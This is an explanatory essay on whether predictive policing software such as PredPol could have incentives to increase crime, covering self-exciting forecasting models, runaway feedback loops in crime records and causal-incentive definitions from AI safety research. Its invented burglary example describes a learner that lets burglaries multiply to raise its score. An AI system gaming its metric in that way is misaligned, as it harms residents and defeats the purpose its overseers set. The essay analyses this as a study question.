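# Could a predictive policing system have incentives to increase the crime it is meant to prevent?

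## How predictive policing systems work and how they are scored

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast crime from records of past crime, so that police can act before an offence happens. The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of a project of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and the UCLA anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, and by 2019 the company counted about 60 American police departments as users. Police use the forecasts and also produce part of the data behind them. An officer who goes to a street because of a forecast may deter a burglary, or may record an offence that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. This raises the suspicion that more crime could improve such a system's score on the measure its makers or users judge it by. Whether it could depends on what data goes into the model, what police do with the forecasts, and which measure counts as success.

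The two main types of predictive policing system are place-based and person-based. Place-based systems forecast where and when crimes will occur, and mark small squares on a map, or flagged boxes, to patrol in a given shift. Person-based systems forecast who will offend, or sometimes who will become a victim, and produce a list of people or a risk grade beside a name. Durham Constabulary in England used one called HART to help officers decide on police bail. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) traces efforts to locate crime hotspots back to the 1930s and actuarial models of reoffending to the 1920s and 1930s. It also reports on a workshop of 30 police officers, community representatives and academics, where every group that rated hotspot mapping called it a medium risk and every group that rated individual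 risk profiling called it unacceptable.

### One day of a place-based system

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the daily routine in detail. The trials used PredPol's method in three LAPD divisions between 2011 and 2013.

Suppose someone in the Southwest Division reports their car stolen on Monday afternoon. The report goes into the police department's records system with a date, a time, an address and a crime type. Once an hour, software on the police server encrypts new reports and sends them to a cloud server, which turns each address into map coordinates. At 4 a.m. on Tuesday, the program re-estimates its parameters from the previous 365 days of reports, computes a crime rate for every 150-by-150-metre square in the division, and ranks the squares. The top twenty, which together cover about 1.3% of the division,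 become the flagged boxes for each twelve-hour shift.

Commanders print the map and hand it out at roll call. In the trial, a random draw decided each day whether officers got this map or one drawn by a human analyst, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to "get in the box" when they had time to spare and to use their own judgement about what to do there. They logged each arrival and departure on the terminal in the car. Crimes recorded on Tuesday are added to the data, the 365-day window moves forward by a day, and the program refits the model at 4 a.m. on Wednesday.

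In a policing feedback loop, forecasts direct patrols, patrols affect which crimes are recorded, and those records influence the next forecasts.

### The self-exciting model

The formula behind PredPol comes from seismology, where it describes earthquakes and their aftershocks. Statisticians call such a model self-exciting, because each event raises the rate of further events for a while. For box n at time t it reads:

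λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)), summed over all earlier crimes i in the box

λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the box at time t. The base rate, μₙ, is constant over the period but differs between boxes. The sum adds a boost for every past crime, where tᵢ is the time of crime i. Each boost starts at θω and fades exponentially, faster if ω is larger. A boost adds up to θ over time, so θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off. If θ is below 1, each chain of further crimes dies out.

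As an invented example, suppose a box has a base rate of 0.02 crimes a day (one every fifty days), with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day. Right after a burglary the boost is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the expected rate doubles to 0.04. After a week about half of the boost remains, and after a month about 5%.

*A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) explains why burglaries can be modeled like earthquakes. The base rate captures the fact that some places have chronically more crime than others, and the self-exciting part captures near-repeats and retaliations. A near-repeat is a crime that follows soon after another one close by. According to *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017), the extra risk fades over weeks or months. It may arise because burglars go back to areas they know or, for other crime types, because gangs retaliate.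 The review also reports a 2014 test by Mohler, in which a model with both parts forecast better than one with only fixed hotspots or only near-repeats.

The program estimates μ, θ and ω by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. Starting from a guess at the parameters, it first calculates, for each past crime, the probability that it was background and the probability that each earlier crime triggered it. In the invented example, a crime one week after the burglary has about a two-thirds probability of being background (0.02 out of 0.03) and a one-third probability of being an aftershock. The program then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the parameters. The base rate μ becomes the number of background crimes divided by the length of the period, θ becomes the share of all crimes that count as aftershocks, and ω comes from the typical delay between a crime and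 its aftershocks. The program repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Two features of this model matter for the question of incentives. First, it does not include patrols, so it cannot represent the effect of its own forecasts on crime. Mohler and colleagues note that police may cut a chain of aftershocks short and that the model does not account for this. Second, the flagged boxes move much less than descriptions of dynamic hotspots suggest. In Southwest, 97% of the model's boxes reappeared the next day, 75% were still in place after fifteen days and 62% after thirty. A square that ranks high can therefore stay on the patrol map for weeks.

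### Incidents, not crime

The times tᵢ in the formula are the times of incidents in police data. Police record only some of the crime that occurs, and the share they record varies with the offence and the place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) states that PredPol forecasts where incidents will be reported or discovered, not where crime will happen, because recorded incidents are its only input.

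Their distinction between the two routes into the record is worth keeping. A reported incident enters because a victim or witness told the police. A discovered incident enters because officers were there and found it. In their simplified model, a neighbourhood A that gets a patrol contributes incident data at the rate

w_d·d_A + w_r·r_A

where d_A is the rate at which visiting officers discover incidents, r_A is the rate at which residents report them, and w_d and w_r are the weights of the two kinds of incident in the data. Without a patrol the neighbourhood contributes only w_r·r_A. The difference, w_d·d_A, is data that exist only because the forecast sent somebody. Ensign and colleagues show that this term can be enough to produce runaway feedback, in which patrols keep going back to the same area whatever the true crime rates are.

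The size of the term in practice is disputed. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler argue that most place-based algorithms use crimes reported by the public, such as robbery, burglary and assault, not arrests. If a loop arises at all, they argue, it pulls patrols towards places where citizens are calling for help. The paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they have a stake in this answer. It still seems right for the Los Angeles trials, which targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, since an owner whose car has vanished has reason to report it whether or not a patrol passed. The argument would not hold for drug sales, because there is seldom anyone who wants to report them.

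Records based on public reports are still incomplete. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that all their target crimes are underreported, and Jorgensen and colleagues cite research in which the chance that police learn of a crime varies with race, sex and age. Recorded crime is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the crime that actually occurs. The difference is easy to forget because people, including researchers, use the word "crime" for both. For instance, when Brantingham and colleagues compute arrests per crime, they count incidents reported to the LAPD, about 180,000 in a typical year, as crimes.

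### What gets a score

A score here is any number that someone uses to train, select or judge a system. "System" is ambiguous, because a department that buys forecasting software has a forecasting model, a patrol plan that uses the forecasts, and a reputation for controlling crime, which the vendor shares. Each can have its own score, and a change that improves one score may not affect the others or may make them worse.

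Expectation-maximisation trains the forecasting model by raising only its likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the past year's incidents. People who compare finished models generally look at forecast accuracy instead, and the simplest measure is the share of recorded crimes that fall inside the flagged boxes. Mohler and colleagues measured this share in "silent" tests, in which officers never received the forecasts, because patrols in the boxes would have biased the result. In Maidstone, in the English county of Kent, 9.8% of the target crimes fell inside the model's boxes, compared with 6.8% for those of a local analyst who spent three to four hours a day on research before placing them. In Southwest Los Angeles, the figures were 4.7% for the model and 2.1% for the analyst.

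Flagging the whole town would raise this share to 100%, so researchers often divide the share of crime by the share of land flagged, which gives the predictive accuracy index (PAI). Maidstone's 9.8% came from 0.11% of the land, for an index of about 85, while Southwest's 4.7% came from 1.32%, for an index of 3.5. Much of that gap arises because twenty boxes cover a much smaller share of Maidstone's 393 square kilometres than of Southwest's 34. Another measure is the share of flagged boxes in which at least one crime occurred.

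A patrol plan needs other measures, since an accurate forecast is of little use if nobody acts on it. One is the fall in recorded crime for a given amount of patrol. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates evidence on crime programmes, reports the Los Angeles result as a 7.4% reduction in crime volume per thousand minutes of patrol. Other measures track what officers do, such as the number of arrests or the hit rate, which is the share of searches (or other police actions) that find an offence. Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests and arrests per recorded crime in the flagged boxes, but their purpose was to test for racial bias, not to grade the software.

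Police departments and vendors usually publicize the change in recorded crime across a whole city. In a recent example, researchers at the University of South Florida (USF) tested a forecasting tool with police in Sarasota, Florida, and USF announced that the tool "was associated with" a nearly 20% reduction in crime. The claim comes from the developers' own university, and its wording leaves open how much of the reduction the tool caused.

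### Use and law in 2026

PredPol no longer exists. The LAPD dropped it in April 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, where the company was based, banned predictive policing two months later. By 2023 the company had renamed itself Geolitica. That August, SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, said it was taking over Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers, and that Geolitica would close at the end of the year.

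Police still use the method, although the firm no longer exists. The Sarasota pilot began in February 2026, and USF said it was for real-time patrol planning, with the police chief and deputy chief using the forecasts to decide how to deploy officers. The US Border Patrol runs predictive units that analyse financial data to pick out drivers for local police to stop, according to a 404 Media report quoted in September on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page.

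Two British projects are easy to confuse. PoliceAI, a national centre for England and Wales, opened in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. It works mostly on evidence and paperwork. Its first-year priorities, listed in the government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), include case files, disclosure, video analysis and transcription, but not crime forecasting. The forecasting project is a national crime map, which the government announced in August 2025 and wants in use by 2030. It would combine data from police, councils and social services to predict where knife crime is likely. The public research funder UKRI has since added the map to its safer streets programme, and *UKRI launch a £50m research and innovation programme* lists developing the map as the next phase.

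*Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the campaign group Liberty, states that British police already use algorithms to predict where crime will happen, who will commit it and who the victims might be. Outsiders have had trouble checking how widely police use these algorithms. The national standard for algorithmic transparency does not bind police forces, and Jorgensen and colleagues found that forces had published only two entries under it as of 2025. PoliceAI has promised a public registry of police AI tools, with a first version by autumn 2026.

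Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Tools that support a human assessment remain lawful if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act classifies other policing uses as high-risk and requires impact assessments, transparency and human oversight for them, although critics cited by Jorgensen and colleagues think the exceptions for law enforcement are broad enough to let many restricted practices continue. Because the prohibition applies to risk assessments of people, it would not cover a tool like PredPol that ranks squares of a city by expected burglaries.

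## What it means for such a system to have an incentive

The machine learning paper *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward, or decreases the loss (a measure of error), that the system receives during training. The system does not have to be aware of the incentive or act on it. A program that ranks squares on a map can therefore have incentives in this sense, even though it has no wishes or motives.

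### Present, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three grades of incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behaviour. The respective opposites are absent, hidden and eschewed.

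An invented example shows how the grades differ. Suppose a system flags one of two boxes each week, and its score is the number of burglaries recorded in the flagged box. This is an odd way to judge crime prevention, but *FairSense* (2025), a work on the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, does something similar by including the total number of discovered incidents among its measures of a policing model's usefulness. The quiet box has one burglary a week whatever the police do. In the busy box, a patrol prevents near-repeats, and without one the burglaries multiply. Police record every burglary.

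| Schedule | Busy box, weeks 1 and 2 | Quiet box, weeks 1 and 2 | Burglaries in flagged boxes | All burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the busy box, then the quiet one | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Flag the quiet box, then the busy one | 3, 4 | 1, 1 | 5 | 9 |

Leaving the busy box alone for a week raises the score from 3 to 5, so an incentive to wait is present even if no system ever does. The incentive is revealed to a learner that tries out schedules and gets credit for the two-week total, because it would settle on waiting after enough fortnights. The learner pursues the incentive if it has started to wait. It might not have started if, for instance, it has only ten fortnights of noisy burglary counts to learn from.

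Now suppose the learner gets credit only for the current week. In week 1 it compares two burglaries in the busy box with one in the quiet box, and flags the busy box right away. Waiting would still give a higher two-week total, so the incentive to wait is present, but it is hidden from this learner. An outside observer would have trouble telling this case from the previous one. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system may fail to pursue an incentive because the incentive is hidden, because the system has too little capacity or training, or by chance.

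PredPol's nightly fit hides incentives in a similar way, because tonight's forecast cannot change the past incidents that the program fits, and its formula leaves out patrols. Carroll and colleagues describe designers deliberately hiding an incentive by optimising with a causal model that leaves out the system's influence on people. If a police department judges PredPol by next year's records, an incentive to influence those records may well be present, even though the fitting procedure works as if it were not. Engineers may not know what is hiding the incentive, and Krueger and colleagues warn that a seemingly innocuous change to the learning algorithm could then reveal it. In their experiments, adding an outer loop of selection was often enough to do this.

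### The path test

How can anyone tell whether an incentive on crime is even possible? One method is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows stand for direct causal influence and whose nodes include a decision and a utility, here the score. For a place-based system the main chain is:

forecast → patrol → crime → record → score

There is also a direct arrow from patrol to record, because patrols discover incidents, and another from forecast to score if the score compares the forecast with the record. Patrols may reduce crime while increasing the number of recorded incidents. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri expects patrols to deter crime by raising the perceived chance of arrest, but also expects low-level offences that used to go undetected to become more likely to enter the data.

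*Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether a decision-maker can influence its utility through a given variable, and gives a graphical criterion for it. As Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, the variable must be on, or at the end of, a directed path from the decision to the utility. Crime is on such a path in the policing diagram, so a control incentive on crime is possible.

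A system can have an incentive to raise crime only if the causal diagram has an arrow from patrol to crime. *FairSense* has no such arrow because it generates all of its crimes independently of the patrols. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates policing in Baltimore, lists among its limitations that it ignores any effect of police presence on the crime rate. In both models the system can still influence its score through the crime record, but not by changing crime itself, so neither simulation could have shown a system learning to raise crime, whatever score its designers had chosen.

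The definition behind the test is more exact than the picture. In an earlier version of this work, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, require that for every best policy there is some situation x and some alternative decision d for which

E[S(C_d) | x] ≠ E[S | x]

Here S is the score under the best policy, and C_d is the crime that would have occurred if the system had made the alternative decision d. S(C_d) is the score if crime changed as though the system had chosen d, but everything else stayed as it was. Everitt and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the decision. One affects the world only through the chosen variable (here, crime), and the other affects it in every other way.

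In the burglary example, the best schedule is to wait, which scores 5. Suppose one copy of the decision affects only crime and flags the busy box first, while the other copy keeps the patrols on the waiting schedule. The busy box then has 2 burglaries in week 1 and 1 in week 2. Officers record 1 burglary in the quiet box in week 1 and 1 in the busy box in week 2, for a score of 2. Because this score differs from 5, there is a control incentive on crime.

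The definition uses "not equal" rather than "greater than", so passing the path test does not by itself show whether the incentive is towards more crime or less. Suppose the score in the example were the share of all burglaries that fall in flagged boxes, instead of their number. Flagging the busy box first would then score 3 out of 5, or 60%, and waiting would score 5 out of 9, or 56%. The schedule with less crime would now score higher, although the arrows in the diagram would be the same.

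The graphical criterion also tests only whether an incentive is possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that, for any graph that meets the criterion, the causal relationships can be filled in so that the score depends entirely on the variable in question. They can also be filled in so that the variable has almost no effect. The graph can therefore rule out an incentive when the path is missing, but it can't confirm that one exists or measure how strong it is.

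Two choices in drawing the diagram are somewhat questionable, how to group decisions and what to treat as a node. The criterion covers a single decision, but police get new forecasts every day. Everitt and colleagues suggest treating a whole policy as one decision, as the two-week schedules above do, but then we can't tell which day's forecast carries the incentive. Carroll and colleagues caution that it is often unclear what the nodes should be. A single node for "crime" combines burglaries and drug sales, which mostly get recorded in different ways, and a path might run through one and not the other.

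### Biased data, side effects and goals

Biased data can produce the same forecasts as an incentive would. An article in the AI Incident Database compares predictive policing with Google Flu Trends, which inferred flu cases that did not exist after Google's own system had added flu-related searches to the data. The article attributes the error to the data, since the algorithm reproduced the patterns in it as expected. To separate the two explanations, one can keep the data fixed and change what the score rewards. If the forecasts stay the same, the score was not causing them.

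In the runaway loop that Ensign and colleagues describe, the update rule follows incident counts, so it would send patrols back to the same areas even if the department scored the system on something else. The loop is still a hard case because measured accuracy may rise as it continues, which can make the system appear designed to raise its score. An incentive would arise if a vendor compared several versions and kept the one with the strongest loop because it looked most accurate. Even then, the incentive would be to influence recorded crime rather than the amount of crime.

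A predictive policing system may raise crime as a side effect that does not improve its score. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses "impact incentive" for a tendency to influence something whether or not the influence helps to gain utility, and "instrumental control incentive" for influence that does help. If patrols drive burglars into the next town, where burglaries do not count toward the score, the extra crime there is a side effect. The case is harder to classify if the burglars move two streets away, into a box that the system flags the following week. The displaced burglaries then add to the score, so this qualifies as an instrumental control incentive under that definition. But the same patrol schedule might have scored best even if the displaced burglaries were not counted, in which case the displacement raises the score but does not explain why the system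 selected those boxes.

An incentive is different from a goal. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent's intention concerns its reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" only for systems whose behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about some objective, and they stress that even this use of the word makes no claim about an AI's mind.

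Suppose the learner that waits is only a table of each schedule's average two-week score, with a rule to pick the highest. It reliably lets burglaries multiply because that raises the count, but nothing in the table represents a burglary, so it is unclear whether it has a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) roughly defines an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. If leaving the busy box alone stopped producing extra burglaries, the averages would shift and the rule would eventually pick another schedule, so the table together with its updating seems to qualify. A frozen copy of the winning schedule would not. It is less clear whether keeping averages amounts to reasoning in Carroll and colleagues' sense, and they acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to apply their criterion, but the answer does not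 change how many burglaries the residents of the busy box suffer.

### The argument in four premises

The suspicion that a predictive policing system could learn to bring about more crime rests on four premises:

1. The score depends on records that the system's outputs influence.
2. Some change that raises crime would improve the score.
3. The system's outputs can bring that change about.
4. Training or selection gives the system credit for it.

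If premises 1 to 3 hold, the system has an incentive to raise crime, and premise 4 reveals it. A particular system may still not pursue that incentive, because it may lack the data or capacity, or have a stronger incentive to do something else. For example, better forecasting might raise its score more than waiting could.

Premises 2 and 3 must be about the same change. Showing that certain crimes improve the score and that patrols cause certain crimes does not establish an incentive, because the crimes may be different. A citywide wave of car thefts might improve the score, but no patrol map could cause one. Heavy-handed patrols might provoke disorder on one street, but the score might not count those offences.

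Premise 1, that forecasts can influence the records used to score them, is the easiest to accept but shows the least by itself. It can hold just because of what officers discover, which distorts the record even if the amount of crime does not change. It does not hold for the silent tests in Maidstone and Los Angeles, because officers never saw the forecasts.

If premise 2 holds but premise 3 does not, more crime would improve the system's score, but the system cannot cause it. Carey and colleagues compare this to a chess program, which would always do better if its opponent resigned at once but may have no way to make that happen. They built their definition to exclude such cases because an incentive that nobody can act on does not help predict behaviour. In the reverse case, patrols can raise crime but the score does not improve, so the extra crime is only a side effect. If the score gets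 worse, selection will work against patrols that raise crime, at least where the extra crime is recorded.

Without premise 4, the incentive is present but hidden. Crime might still rise by accident, because hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, as Krueger and colleagues note. Whether premise 4 holds depends partly on how far ahead the system optimises. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot make a user addicted in a single step, and that optimising over many steps gives it more opportunity for this kind of influence. Near-repeat burglaries likewise take days or weeks to build up, so a system rewarded for one shift at a time has little to gain from them.

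### Is "incentive" the wrong word?

Some readers will object that this treats a statistical model as an agent, when a formula with three parameters per box does not respond to incentives as burglars and police chiefs do. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers the same objection about manipulation, that an AI lacks the capacity for an incentive or an intention, and proposes imputing them from the designers, the product, the user or the foreseeable effects. That may suit a court that has to assign liability, but it doesn't establish whether the software itself has an incentive, because the imputed incentive could be the vendor's alone.

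The definition of an incentive requires only a score and a process that selects behaviour by that score. Carey and colleagues say that both a chess player and a chess program often have an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. An analyst can use such incentives to predict behaviour, imperfectly, without knowing what goes on inside the player, by assuming that the player is "smart enough" to do what helps. The table of averages in the burglary example has no inner life, but an analyst who knew its scoring rule could still predict that it would come to wait.

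The objection has some force against loose wording. Everitt and colleagues write of what an agent "wants to control", which suggests more than their definition contains. The objection is also largely right where no selection takes place. Saying only that an incentive is present tells us little, because almost any forecaster would score better in a world that was easier to predict, as a weather forecaster would in a desert. PredPol's nightly fit does not select forecasts by their effect on future crime. We can use an incentive to predict how such a program will behave only if someone or something compares versions of it by their later results and keeps the ones that did best.

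## How patrols distort crime records without any incentive

Police records can change enormously when officers change where they look, even without forecasting software. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research by Golub and colleagues on New York, where police began to concentrate on minor public offences in the early 1990s. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Enforcement and arrests both shifted from the transit system and the tourist areas near lower Manhattan to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests by the housing police rose from none in 1994 to 3,769 in 2003, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. Changes in public marijuana use are unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise in arrests over nine years, or such a steep fall on the subway.

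With predictive policing, distorted crime records can also change where police patrol, which can distort the records further. If this feedback loop is real, premise 1 holds, because the system's outputs influence the records people use to score it. But the loop could also explain any rise in recorded crime without an incentive. Most of the evidence for the loop comes from simulations in which nobody selects systems based on their results, so the problems in those simulations arise without an incentive.

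### Drug records in Oakland

Showing that a crime record is distorted requires knowing about the crimes missing from it. In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) studied drug offences in Oakland, California, because public health surveys record drug use whether or not the police caught the user. They used a synthetic population, a made-up list of residents that matches the statistics of the real city. According to the American Mathematical Society, the list gave each resident a gender, age, race, household income and home location based on the 2010 census. Lum and Isaac took from a 2011 national survey the probability that a person with a given profile had used illegal drugs in the past year, then assigned drug use at random according to those probabilities.

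The resulting map of drug use was fairly even and varied mostly with population density. The police map, by contrast, showed drug arrests concentrated in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records and counted how often it would have flagged each box in 2011. The algorithm mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups.

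This run had no feedback loop, though people often cite these figures as evidence of one. The algorithm used the historical records, and its simulated patrols added nothing to them. Lum and Isaac added a loop in a second run by increasing the number of crimes observed in each flagged box by 20% and giving the algorithm those extra crimes on the following days. The predicted crime rate in flagged boxes then rose more, relative to the rate elsewhere, than it did without the extra crimes.

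Because the 20% was an assumption, the second run shows which way the forecasts move if patrols find more crime, but not how far they would have moved in Oakland. An increase of 20% does seem large enough to matter to this kind of model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* describes an experiment in which PredPol's co-founder Brantingham added crimes to a dataset to imitate biased recording by officers. Adding 10% moved the model's parameters by more than one standard deviation.

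The Markup (2021), a news outlet, noted that the Oakland study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and the company said it did not forecast drug crime at all. Isaac replies that he and Lum chose drug offences because the health survey gave them something to compare the records with. He also cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict for San Francisco's police. Another objection is that people don't always use drugs at home, where the synthetic population places them. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near a person's home. This only partly answers the objection, but the result about feedback doesn't depend on her answer, because the second run compares the algorithm's forecasts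 with its own earlier forecasts, not with the survey.

### Two areas and one officer

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to a model that they could solve mathematically. A single officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area. Every day goes like this:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. Its colour decides which area the officer visits.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
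3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of that area's colour. If not, leave the urn alone.

The share of balls in each colour is the system's current estimate of where crime is, and also the chance that the corresponding area gets tomorrow's patrol. The model makes the favourable assumptions that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go and that the rates never change.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate. The urn can still settle at any split between them. In the long run, the share of A's balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. If the urn starts with one of each, every share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. A few chance finds in one area send the officer back there, the return visits produce more finds, and the other area gets fewer chances to catch up. If the officer instead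 chose where to go each morning by tossing a fair coin, they would eventually learn that the two areas had the same crime rate.

Now let A have a crime rate of 10% and B a rate of 11%. If B currently holds a share x of the balls, the chance that the next ball added belongs to B is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

At x = 50% this comes to 52.4%, and at x = 90% it comes to 90.8%. The result is larger than x for any x between 0 and 1, so new balls tend to raise B's share until it reaches 1. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share converges to 1 with probability 1, so in the limit every patrol goes to B, although almost half of the crime is in A.

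That result describes the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, with one visit a day, B would need about 8,000 years to reach even two thirds of the balls, which is too slow to matter to any police department.

The loop runs much faster with realistic numbers. Ensign and colleagues took the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents and started the urn with the number of past incidents in each, 609 and 379. They updated it using estimates of daily drug-use incidents from Lum and Isaac's data, 3.69 and 2.82. They also gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each round, to imitate how PredPol drops old crimes from its time window. In simulations of 1,000 days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the area with the higher rate. The gap between the rates is wider here than in the 10% and 11% example, and removing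 balls leaves fewer in the urn, so each new ball shifts the proportions more (although Ensign and colleagues report similar results without removing balls).

They also compared the busiest area with one picked at random. The random area had 7 recorded incidents and the busiest had 609, although estimated drug use was only about a third lower in the random area. The urn's starting proportions therefore understate the random area's share of drug use, and the error can't be corrected if the model hardly ever sends police there.

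### When victims report crimes too

An urn model in which balls are added only when officers discover incidents fits drug enforcement reasonably well, but it fits burglary poorly because victims report burglaries regardless of where officers are. Ensign and colleagues therefore also solve a version in which both reported and discovered incidents add balls.

Of the two Oakland areas, the busier one, B, has 3.69 of the 6.51 daily incidents, so its correct share of patrols is 56.7%. If B gets exactly that share, and reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, reports add 0.5 × 3.69 = 1.845 a day to B's count and 0.5 × 2.82 = 1.41 to that of the other area, A. Discoveries depend on where the officer goes, and add 1.845 × 0.567 = 1.05 to B's count and 1.41 × 0.433 = 0.61 to A's. B's share of the new data is then about 58.9%, which is higher than its share of crime. If patrols follow the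 data, B's share of the data keeps rising by smaller amounts until it equals B's share of patrols.

Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the stopping point, which works if B is the area where officers find more:

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ )

Here x* is A's final share of patrols and λ* is its correct share, 0.433. κ is the total weight of reported incidents divided by the weighted difference between the two discovery rates, 3.255 / 0.435 = 7.48. The formula gives x* = 0.401, so B ends with 59.9% of the patrols instead of the correct 56.7%.

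Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports can weaken the distortion but never quite remove it. This is true in their model, but it seems at least as important that the distortion has become small. The busier area gets about three patrols in every hundred that it shouldn't. How small it is depends on the mix of incidents, as the same formula shows when the weights change:

| Weight of reported incidents | Patrols going to the busier area |
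|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 100% | 56.7% (correct) |

Drug sales belong near the top of this table and car theft near the bottom. The claim that predictive policing creates runaway feedback may therefore be right for one offence and badly exaggerated for another, even in the same city.

PredPol's own algorithm gave less regular results than the urn model. Ensign and colleagues retrained it every day on the previous 180 days of incidents and chose the area to patrol at random, in proportion to the predicted rates. Over 300 simulated years, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct values. The algorithm still seemed susceptible to runaway feedback when the data included many reported incidents.

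The mixed model also assumes that patrols don't affect what victims report, but there is some evidence that they do. Isaac cites a study by Levitt of 26 large American cities, in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% rise in the rate at which people reported household larcenies. If the same holds for neighbourhoods, patrols slightly increase reported incidents too, so these reports also contribute to the feedback loop. But policing can also reduce reporting. Isaac cites an estimate that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. It is therefore unclear whether patrols would raise or lower reports in a given neighbourhood, or by how much.

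### Correcting the record

The distortion comes from counting discovered crimes without adjusting for how often officers patrolled each area. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding some of the discoveries. When an officer finds a crime, the program draws a second ball and adds a ball for that crime only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. The program therefore discards a larger share of the incidents discovered in areas that get more patrols.

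Suppose B, with its crime rate of 11%, gets 90 of every 100 visits. The officer finds about 9.9 crimes there and 1 in A, so B appears in the raw data to have nearly ten times as much crime. The correction keeps each incident from B with a probability of 10% and each incident from A with a probability of 90%. On average that leaves 0.99 from B and 0.9 from A, a ratio of 11 to 10, which is the ratio of the true rates. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

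Reported incidents don't need this thinning, because they arrive whether or not anyone patrols. In the mixed version, reports from the area without a patrol get full weight, which makes up for the discoveries nobody could make there. The correction filters the input data without changing the forecasting program. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts fluctuated noisily around the correct shares.

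The correction discards more than four fifths of the discovered incidents in the example above. It also requires knowing whether officers discovered each incident or the public reported it, and how likely each area was to get a patrol. These probabilities would be a problem in practice. In the Los Angeles trials, the algorithm's map always included the twenty highest-ranked boxes and never included the others. The correction drops every discovered incident from a box that is certain to get a patrol, and a box that never gets one has no discovered incidents to keep. A department would have to send some patrols at random for the method to work.

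The correction recovers the true crime rates only if officers discover crime at the true rate and residents report it at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solutions might not work without this assumption. Filtering can adjust for how often officers patrol an area, but it can't account for burglaries that victims never report.

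### Unequal reporting and later simulations

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied that problem in 2021 with a simulation of Bogotá, which the Baltimore study summarises. They generated artificial crimes with a self-exciting model and removed some to match each district's rate of victimisation. They treated the rest as the "true" crimes, then kept only the share that victims in each district report. A self-exciting model and a simple moving average both predicted too few hotspots in districts where people report less, whatever the actual level of crime.

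Akpinar and colleagues did not model patrols or what officers discover, so their simulation has no feedback. The map is wrong from the start, and nothing in the simulation makes it worse. A map can therefore be biased even without a feedback loop. Using victims' reports weakens the loop but does not correct for unequal reporting.

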